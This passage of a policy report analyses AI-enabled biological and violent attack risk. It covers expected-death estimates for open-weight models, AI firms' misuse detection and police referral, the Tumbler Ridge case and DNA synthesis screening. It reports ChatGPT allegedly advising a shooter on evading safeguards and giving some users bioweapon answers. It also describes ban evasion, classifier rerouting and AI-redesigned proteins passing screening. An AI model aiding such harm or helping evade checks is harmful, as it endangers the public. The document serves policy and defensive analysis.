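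The two studies give fairly similar increases, fivefold for the experts' highest figure and sevenfold for GovAI's. But they are not independent, because Righetti used the institute's survey to set some of his parameters. They also measure different risks. The institute asked about epidemics from any human cause, while GovAI counted only lone attackers but included smaller epidemics.

### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

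Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a much higher estimate for open-weight models in particular. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he estimates that releasing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had that ability. This is an average over possible outcomes, so most years would have no deaths and a very rare year could have tens of millions. Even so, he thinks people mainly concerned with AI takeover should not campaign against such releases.

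The inputs he gives do not produce a figure of 100,000. He puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks open models of this kind would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". At 0.1%, the expected toll is 30,000 a year. To reach 100,000 with pandemics of that size, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, which is too high to describe as "somewhat more than 0.1%".

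Greenblatt suggests where the rest might come from but gives no calculation. He notes that pandemic deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that rare events far worse than COVID-19 account for much of the average. He also thinks that one attack could inspire others. As a made-up example of how the tail could close the gap, suppose there is an added 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 1 million people, a 0.1% chance of one that kills 30 million, and a 0.03% chance of one that kills 200 million. These contribute 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 expected deaths, so the least likely pandemic accounts for more than half of the total of 100,000.

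A central disagreement is therefore how much weight to give such extreme events. Righetti found that most methods based on past epidemics give an average death toll of between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduces the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The forecasters he surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics of that size were much less likely than the historical record implies.

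Greenblatt's figure is about eight times GovAI's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year, but the inputs behind the two estimates give closer results. Righetti assumed a larger increase in the chance of an epidemic, 0.9 percentage points, and a much lower average toll. Multiplying his central values gives about 22,500 extra deaths a year, compared with 30,000 from Greenblatt's stated inputs. Most of the remaining difference comes from the tail of the distribution and from Righetti's use of medians. Greenblatt calls his estimate quite uncertain. Both figures are for models with a certain level of ability, and no study has shown that any current open-weight model has it.

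### Why have there been so few attackers?

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the money and the will to kill on a large scale. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Its biological programme failed despite several attempts to produce agents such as anthrax, possibly in part because of poor hygiene in production. The cult then turned to the nerve agent sarin. Its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a group with such resources might have hoped.

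Some members of the Rajneeshees, a religious movement with a commune in Oregon, had the more limited aim of keeping other residents from voting in a local election. In 1984 they contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. The attack showed that amateurs could sicken hundreds of people with a biological agent, but salmonella seldom kills and doesn't cause pandemics.

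Sceptics often cite Aum because the cult achieved so little for the money it spent. But Aum also shows that people intent on mass harm do exist. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought the cult might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible at the time. An AI adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes, though it is impossible to know whether its members would have listened.

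Most terrorists want publicity or political change rather than as many deaths as possible, and a bomb or a gun serves that purpose with less effort. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes terrorist groups as cautious about new technology. A weapon that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it can attract police attention. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade.

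A contagious disease has another drawback for attackers, because it can spread to their own families and supporters. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, neither of which is contagious. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, including five in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks.

This restraint may not extend to everyone. Some doomsday cults and people who think humanity should die out would accept, or even want, indiscriminate killing. People who act alone may also have fewer friends and allies they would want to spare. A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that there are already many cheap ways to do great damage, and hardly anyone uses them. Greenblatt agreed that potential attackers are few. But he estimates the risk at around one in a thousand a year, and a handful of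 moderately competent people would be enough to create a risk that size.

The historical record is good evidence that few people intend to cause mass harm with biological weapons, but weaker evidence that the number would stay low if success became easier. Some people may have chosen other weapons or given up the idea because biology was too hard.

### Could AI change intent as well?

The simplest way for AI to increase the number of attempts is to make them look worthwhile. Righetti compares someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success with someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. The second person is more likely to start. This depends on how useful people believe AI to be, so an overrated model could increase attempts without increasing success. Many of these extra plotters would be incompetent and easy to catch, but they would still take up police time.

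AI could also encourage people who are already drawn to violence. Recruiters and friends have often done this, and CSIS warns that a chatbot could take their place by answering questions, confirming grievances and keeping an isolated person engaged for months. Such a chatbot is easier to build with open-weight models, which even a mediocre programmer can adapt. Hugging Face hosted almost 370,000 text-generating models in May 2026.

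CSIS also warns against treating this as a simple cause. Most isolated people never become terrorists, and most people who see extremist propaganda reject it. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent but does not foresee a great increase in sophisticated attacks. This assessment is about terrorism in general. The small risk of a catastrophe could still rise, because a few more capable people could matter a great deal there.

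In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expect AI-assisted planning to raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. They think it gives people something like a human adviser without anyone else having to know about the plot. They are less sure that attacks would become more severe, because the physical obstacles remain. They rate how likely each of these increases is but don't estimate how large it would be, so their work supports the direction of the change in GovAI's estimate but not its size.

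Publicity could have a larger and more sudden effect. Some studies suggest that media coverage of suicides and mass shootings leads to imitation. Greenblatt fears that a few early incidents involving AI could make bioterrorism a familiar idea in the same way, and he acknowledges that writing about it in public adds slightly to that risk. Righetti cites research suggesting that COVID-19 did not make biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. But a natural pandemic is a poor test of what would follow a successful attack, because it gives no one a method to copy.

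A method of attack can spread quickly once it has worked. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. Drones are cheap, ready-made and easy to practise with, so the use of biological weapons would probably spread much more slowly. But the example is a reason not to assume that attempts are independent and arrive at a steady rate. An average of five a year could mean several quiet years followed by 20 attempts in a single year, and a police force that can handle five might miss many of the 20.

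### Lone attackers, insiders, groups and states

GovAI's estimate covers only lone attackers, and Righetti suggests treating it as a lower bound for biological risk as a whole. Zhang's thesis offers a way to compare lone attackers with other types of attacker by grading people on six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, facilities, money and time. Because the scheme leaves out motive, it helps to show what different attackers could do but not how many there are.

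Lone novices have the most to gain from AI, because knowledge is one of the main things they lack. They may not need much money. Zhang draws on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. That amount is within the range Righetti gives for laboratory equipment.

A great advantage of working alone is that fewer people can give the plot away. A study that Righetti cites found that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. He cautions that it is unclear how much they did in that time.

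Insiders are people whose work or studies give them legitimate access to laboratories, materials or computer systems. Zhang's example is a radicalised microbiologist with graduate training and less than $1,000, who works alone in a shared university laboratory over several months. This person needs little teaching, so AI would be more useful for planning and troubleshooting. Righetti assumes that biology PhDs are ten times as likely as other science graduates to try, partly because they know more about what is possible. The suspected sender of the anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. Insiders are few, but they are already capable, and taking open-weight models off the internet would do little to stop them.

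Organised groups can divide the work, pay specialists and keep going after a failure that would make one person give up. A group with a small fraction of Aum's money could rent the hardware for the largest open models and so avoid inference providers' checks. But it would have to recruit people, and any of them could talk, make a mistake or inform the police. With their greater resources, groups might do more with the same AI model than a lone attacker, even if the model adds less to what they know.

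States have the least need for a public model. Estimates cited by Righetti put the cost of past biological weapons programmes at about $30 million for South Africa, $80 million for Iraq and $35 billion for the Soviet Union. A government with that budget can hire experts and build its own facilities. Unlike a lone attacker, it also has territory and a population that others can retaliate against. The greater worry may be a state that helps a group it does not fully control. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could shorten the years of training and contact that such relationships now require, but they are least confident in this part of their analysis.

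Zhang describes a criminal hacking group of five people who want money and plan for days instead of months. Many such groups already exist, and AI could help them learn about a target and attack it faster. They have little reason to cause mass deaths, because doing so would bring no ransom and would attract a lot of police attention. An estimate of catastrophic hacking would need to separate these groups from the much smaller number of people who want to destroy vital services, and from criminals who might destroy them by accident.

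*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, Belfer Center, 2026) takes a different approach. It starts from the assumption that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened, then examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. The paper includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may occur. The predictions are falsifiable, which is an advantage over an estimate of a one-in-a-thousand risk that decades without an attack could hardly disprove. But they can be fully tested only if a major attack happens.

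## Who can see a model being misused, and when do they tell the police?

A company that runs a closed model can read what its users type, and it usually responds to misuse by banning the user without telling the police. An inference provider that hosts an open-weight model could read just as much, but it may not check or keep what users send. When people run a model on their own computers, the only record of their questions may be on those computers.

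### How a closed service decides whom to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a user's prompt can lead OpenAI to notify the police. Automated systems scan what users write and how their accounts behave. Trained reviewers read whatever the systems flag, along with the rest of the conversation and the account's earlier activity. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

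When a company bans a user, it usually doesn't tell the police. OpenAI says it looks for the banned user's other accounts, tries to stop the user from opening new ones, and considers appeals.

Some investigations start with a tip from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud network that OpenAI learned of through a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic also uses investigators alongside its automated systems. One Anthropic study covers 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking.

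OpenAI's requirement that a risk be imminent before it tells the police suits a planned shooting better than a biological plot. Someone starting a laboratory project may be a year away from being able to hurt anyone, and may ask the most revealing questions early. If a company waits until the harm is imminent, the plotter may no longer need the model. OpenAI says it applies its criteria flexibly, because users may not mention a target, a weapon or a date, but the risk must still be imminent.

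### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. The attack was far smaller than catastrophic misuse would be, but the case shows in unusual detail how a company decided not to call the police.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that systems that scan for misuse, including the possible furthering of violence, had detected the account. Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* relays a Wall Street Journal report that employees urged the company's leaders to warn the police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI explained that it had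 not identified "credible or imminent planning", Global News reported. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting.

Later that month, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had loosened its criteria for police referrals and would now refer the same account. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* noted that Van Rootselaar had used a second account to get around her ban. OpenAI found that account only after the killings.

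OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months" before it wrote to the minister, according to Global News, so the new criteria were probably in force before the shooting. If so, reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria might have led to a referral in time. Solomon asked for such a review in March, when he told OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since the police would have had some alarming conversations to act on but perhaps no crime.

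Canadian ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its procedures, The Logic reported. Canada's AI safety institute has since gained access to those procedures, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*.

British Columbia sued OpenAI. In September and November 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were details of Van Rootselaar's conversations. It reported that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, advised her on avoiding its safeguards and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the September article did not describe its sources.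 If the account is accurate, OpenAI's model was helping her, so the company's failure went beyond its decision not to call the police.

Outsiders have found it hard to check what happened. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February and in September ordered the company to produce it. OpenAI then challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

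Similar disputes have reached the United States. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning the attacks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world help.

### Users who asked about biological weapons

The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that OpenAI had banned them without telling the authorities. *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (CybersecAsia, 2026) gives the date. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*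 (Pearl, 2026). The questions began in the summer of 2025. Some users got detailed answers, and specialists who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate.

OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons and that it refers such cases to the police when it finds a credible real-world danger. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that the company had no legal duty to report any of them.

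Most of these people were probably not planning mass murder. Righetti's figures imply two or three attempts a year. Even if everyone behind those attempts had used ChatGPT, they would have been a tiny share of the hundreds who asked. The rest could have been students, crime writers, curious people or people testing the safeguards. Some may have wanted to poison one person, which would be a matter for the police but not a catastrophe.

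But specialists could examine a few hundred cases a year, spread over many countries. OpenAI could have looked for signs that a user was acting on the answers, such as trying to buy equipment, and referred only those users. It may have done something like this before deciding that none of the cases met its test. The reports do not show whether that decision was wrong, because they leave out what each user wrote and what the reviewers knew.

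### Anthropic's biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure what the people intended.

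The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The text suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

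Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. It also changed the platform to send biology questions to models with looser safeguards, so Anthropic would no longer receive the requests that had worried it most.

In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, and the company thinks the weaker ones provided mostly clerical help. The third case involved a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox using Claude Opus 5. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

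The last two cases involved work on venoms and toxins that could lead to either painkillers or weapons. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic eventually banned these users for being in countries it does not serve. Without that rule, it might have had no clear reason to ban them.

These cases suggest that a company can read months of detailed work and still not know whether it is for a medicine or a weapon. They are poor evidence that anyone was plotting an attack. Anthropic describes telling a government in only the first of the five. The company also reviewed 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

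Anthropic concludes that filters are not enough, and that providers also need to verify users' identities and keep some data to investigate misuse. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells closed models, because a closed service can do both. The evidence still supports much of it, because only an investigation of the whole platform showed what the first grant application was part of.

### Who could see an open-weight model in use?

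With an open-weight model, information that a closed service keeps in one place is split among several companies, and some of it may not exist. Practices vary, but the division usually looks like this:

| Party | What it normally records | What authorities could require it to record | Where its view ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | Internet addresses, times and files, plus account details if the user logs in | Verified identities for downloads of certain models | After the download |
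| Inference provider | Account, payments and amount of use, and sometimes prompts and answers | Verified identities and flagged conversations | When the user moves to another host |
| Cloud company | Customer, payments and machines rented | Verified identities and a stated purpose for large rentals | Usually at the rented machine, whose contents the customer controls |
| Network operator | Subscriber, and some data on connections and traffic | More detailed connection records, kept for longer | At encrypted content, and at anything done offline |
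| User's own device | Model files and often past conversations | Little without changes to the device or its software | Other people see nothing until someone examines it |

A download record shows only that someone obtained a legal file. People download popular open models millions of times a month, so these records are almost useless for finding an unknown plotter, though they could help confirm what a known suspect had. Downloads of models altered to no longer refuse requests are slightly more informative, but many people want such models for lawful reasons. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common search term for them. Hugging Face can remove a model or ask users to identify themselves, but neither measure affects people who get a copy elsewhere.

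The inference provider is the best place to look for misuse, because the prompts and answers pass through its machines. It could run the same kinds of checks as OpenAI, but many providers appear not to. RUSI reviewed the published documentation of five prominent providers and found that none described a mandatory external filter on every prompt and answer. Where the providers offered filters, customers could generally configure them, call them separately or leave them out. The providers might monitor users without saying so, but the finding still suggests that a user looking for an unfiltered host would probably find one.

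Many AI companies also offer zero data retention, meaning they do not store a customer's prompts and answers. A filter can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but investigators cannot read the conversation later. The platform in Anthropic's first case used such a service. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this too.

A user may also be wrong about which company handles their prompts. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. By its account, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days. These included surveillance footage of a single person, sent by a user who was probably linked to the Chinese military and thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. These are Anthropic's own findings, and it competes with both companies. If they are right, an American company read the prompts of some people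 who had chosen a service from the developer of an open model. A detection system could not rely on this access, because it depended on forwarding that Anthropic is trying to stop.

Cloud companies know much less about how models are used. Many inference providers rent machines from them, so the cloud company knows the provider but not the people typing the prompts. If someone rents machines to run a model themselves, the cloud company has that person's account and payment details. It can see that the machines are busy, but it can't normally see what the person is asking the model.

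A network operator can often tell that a subscriber connected to an AI service or downloaded a very large file, but encryption hides the content of the conversation. The large file could also be a video game, and running a downloaded model at home creates no network traffic.

The device running the model may hold the fullest evidence, since many programs for running models save conversations. The police generally need a suspect before they can examine the device, and the law limits when they may do so. Its records therefore help mainly to investigate or prove a plot already discovered in some other way.

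Providers of closed models occasionally see evidence of what users run on their own systems. Anthropic found that a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build targeting software was also running a self-hosted model on an internal network. It learned this because he connected the software to both models. Anthropic also banned a group in Yemen that was developing guided missiles, and had evidence that the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

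RUSI notes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. Criminals may well prefer them because they are better and easier to use. But closed-model companies are also the ones that look for misuse and publish what they find, so most documented cases would involve closed models even if criminals used both kinds equally.

### Self-hosted models that anyone can reach

Some people who run their own models leave them open to the internet. In January 2026, researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a study of machines running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open models. They scanned the internet over 293 days and found about 175,000 machines in 130 countries that strangers could use. Nearly half advertised models that could use tools, meaning they could run code or work with other software as well as produce text. About 200 used a standard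 set of instructions meant to remove a model's restrictions.

These numbers show that self-hosting is common and that many owners are careless about security, but they reveal little about crime. A scan can detect which models a machine offers and how they are set up, but it does not capture the owner's conversations. The 200 machines with restrictions removed are about 0.1% of the total, and even their owners may have had harmless reasons for removing them.

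The count is also a poor estimate of how many people host models. Home internet addresses change, so the scan could have counted some machines more than once. It would also have missed every machine that accepts no outside connections, including those of a careful plotter. Refusing outside connections is Ollama's default setting.

Exposed machines also make police work harder, because strangers can use them without the owner's knowledge. Investigators who trace traffic from such a machine are led to its owner, who may be a victim. Warning owners and helping them secure their machines would reduce this problem without anyone having to read prompts.

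### Would filters at inference providers help?

A mandatory filter would be most useful against people who take the easiest route. A filter at the large providers would cover many users who could not afford to host a frontier model themselves. Ready-made filters exist and are usually much smaller than the models they monitor, so computing power should not be a great obstacle.

False alarms could cost an inference provider more, because customers whose legitimate work was blocked could quickly switch to a rival selling the same model. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 also flagged more harmless coding requests. A filter limited to a narrow set of biological and chemical topics would affect fewer people than one that also covered hacking.

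Filters that check one message at a time can also miss misuse that is spread over many. OpenAI says some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations, and the weapons developers whom Anthropic banned had split their work across many sessions. A provider that stores nothing cannot reconstruct the pattern. If a user divides the work among several providers, each may see too little of it to be worried. OpenAI and Anthropic already share some findings with other companies, but such arrangements would cover open models only if inference providers joined them.

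Moving to another host is easy when several companies offer the same model. The operator in Anthropic's first case did not need to ask its customers to move, because it rerouted their questions. A rule in one country would therefore push some determined users towards providers abroad. It would still affect people who did not know about the alternatives or did not look for them, and they may include many of the novices AI would help most.

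### Checking who the customers are

Know-your-customer checks would give investigators a name once they had a reason for suspicion. At cloud companies, the checks could cover only customers who rent enough hardware to run a large model. At the rental prices RUSI estimates for Kimi K3, most of those customers would be businesses, and many already have contracts and invoices in their own names. The checks would not cover small models that run on a laptop.

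In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained certain large AI models. The proposal would have left a gap for open-weight models, because a person who downloads a finished model does not have to train it. A rule on misuse would also need to cover running models, which many legitimate companies rent machines to do.

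Identity checks also fail when people use someone else's identity. In its September report, Anthropic says Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to reach Claude in one operation. Criminal hackers used a stolen access key for about three weeks, and their activity would have appeared under the victim's name. These were organised groups, and a lone novice would probably find it harder to do the same. But Van Rootselaar got around a ban with just a second account. If OpenAI had verified users' identities, it might have noticed that both accounts belonged to the same person.

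The main drawback of these checks is that ordinary customers would lose their anonymity. A company that collects identity documents and keeps conversations holds sensitive data that thieves or governments could obtain. Privacy is one reason people choose open models. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, self-hosting meant that its sensitive data did not have to leave the company, according to Lawfare. Strict checks at providers could lead more customers who value privacy to self-host, and the authorities would then see less.

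### A duty to tell the police

A legal duty to report dangerous users would address the gap that Tumbler Ridge exposed. Each company now sets its own reporting threshold and can change it without telling anyone. But if the law punished companies for missing threats and not for making needless reports, they would report too much to protect themselves. American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about. That duty is easier to apply because the material is itself illegal, while a nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about a toxin.

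In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) responded to the Tumbler Ridge case by arguing for openness about how companies handle such users instead of more reports to the police. Companies could be more open and also report more. They could publish their thresholds, how many accounts they ban for violence or weapons, and how many they refer. Police forces could tell them how many referrals turned out to involve a real threat. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether a company reports too few people or too many.

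For biological weapons, the duty would work better if it did not depend on imminence. It could apply when a user seeks dangerous help and appears to be acting on it, for instance by trying to obtain materials or a place to work. This would exclude most people who are merely curious and allow a referral months before an attack. But a company's reviewers would have to make hard judgements about science, as Anthropic's cases show.

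The same duty would achieve little at an inference provider that neither reads nor stores what its customers write, unless lawmakers first required some monitoring. As a compromise, the provider could automatically scan prompts for a few catastrophic topics and keep only the flagged conversations, for a limited time, for a trained person to review. That would protect most customers' privacy better than storing everything, though a machine would still scan every message. It would have no effect on people who run models on their own computers, so the authorities would have to detect their plots through something other than their conversations with the model.

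## Where does a plot become visible outside the computer?

A model can give a plotter instructions, but a physical attack still takes materials, equipment, a place to work, money and often other people. Suppliers, banks, landlords, colleagues and relatives may notice some of this, whether the advice came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. A step that someone can watch or control is called a chokepoint. For biological weapons, specialists put most of their hope in the chokepoint of buying synthetic DNA and RNA.

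### How suppliers check DNA orders

A biologist who needs a particular stretch of DNA can send its sequence to a supplier and receive the molecule by post. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus this way, without starting from a natural sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening of DNA synthesis orders back to that experiment. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written software that suppliers could use to check orders voluntarily.

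Screening software compares each DNA or RNA order with sequences of concern, which are stretches associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match is only weak evidence of danger, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives. Suppliers can reduce false alarms by flagging an order only if its closest known match comes from a regulated organism. In its guidance for suppliers, the US health department (HHS, 2023) recommended that screening eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whether or not the organism is regulated.

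When the software flags an order, the supplier's staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decide whether to make the DNA. Gammack describes this process from a supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. HHS also advises suppliers to verify anyone who buys a benchtop synthesizer (a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory) that could produce sequences of concern.

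A supplier knows less than an AI company about what a customer is thinking, but it has a name, a payment and a delivery address, and the order shows that someone is trying to obtain the material rather than just asking about it. The supplier can also stop the attempt by refusing to sell. In the formula for successful attacks given earlier, a refusal lowers the share of plots that would succeed, and a report to the police raises the share that the police stop.

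Intent can still be hard to judge. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might order the same sequence, and an insider at a reputable laboratory would pass most customer checks.

### What the checks can miss

AI can weaken the comparison step by redesigning a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used AI to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through existing screening programs. One program flagged less than a quarter of them. After software updates, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer models rated most likely to work.

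These rates can't be compared directly, because the first covers all the variants and the second only the most worrying ones. The updated programs flagged a smaller share of the full set. The researchers did the test entirely on computers, so it doesn't establish how many of the variants would have been harmful. A novice following published work would be more likely to order a known sequence, which ordinary screening is designed to catch, so the weakness matters more for people skilled enough to design something new.

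A more basic gap is that some suppliers don't screen. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer. Each supplier also sees only its own orders, so it may miss a worrying pattern spread across several suppliers.

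*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 90% of the suppliers that screen met the second standard, a plotter who chose a supplier at random would face an effective check about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A plotter who knew which suppliers did not screen would be much more likely to avoid a check, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure. That makes it harder to publish test results that would show legislators and honest customers which suppliers are careless.

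Suppliers are also spread across many countries. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and strict American rules would lose much of their effect if customers could order from places with looser rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that foreign suppliers would adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. That would work less well for companies that don't sell to the United States.

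### The law at the end of 2026

The United States has binding rules on screening DNA orders for some buyers, Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Union has a proposal. The Counterfactual, a blog on AI and biosecurity, wrote earlier in the year that no country had a law requiring suppliers to screen orders. The American policy issued since then is a condition of government funding and does not bind every supplier.

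The White House issued the policy, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, lists the requirements for suppliers in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* They must check who their customers are, keep records for at least eight years, and screen all but the shortest sequences with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

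Suppliers were already asked to report suspicious orders under the 2024 framework, which the new policy replaces. Under the new policy, the operators of verified screening software will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. NIST is to set the timetable and procedures. The number of flagged orders the FBI would have to examine to find one plotter depends on the base rate, which a later section works through.

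A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027. They also require new benchtop synthesizers to block any job that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new US rules on synthetic DNA, reports that scientists interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules don't cover machines already in laboratories, and that scientists can modify organisms without ordering synthetic genes. Kevin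 Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found some terms vague, and hoped that suppliers would screen all their customers, since the policy covers only those with federal funding.

That limit matters a great deal for the threat from open-weight models. GovAI estimates that biology PhDs account for most of the present risk from lone attackers, and many of them work in federally funded laboratories. If AI gave far more science graduates the ability to make a virus, most of the risk would come from people who might work at home, using their own savings. The policy would protect against them only if their supplier chose to apply the same checks to everyone.

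In January, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. It would direct the Commerce Department to write screening rules. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the rules would require suppliers to check both orders and customers, and NIST would set up a facility for testing biosecurity tools. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. California has considered a similar law.

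Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation helped organise the letter. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace orders. The signatories have interests of their own. Screening costs AI companies little and shifts part of the burden of preventing misuse away from their models, while DNA makers that already screen would no longer lose orders to those that don't.

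The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but it is voluntary. Ministers were considering legislation in August 2026, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option was to amend existing law to require suppliers to verify that their customers were legitimate and report certain concerns to the authorities.

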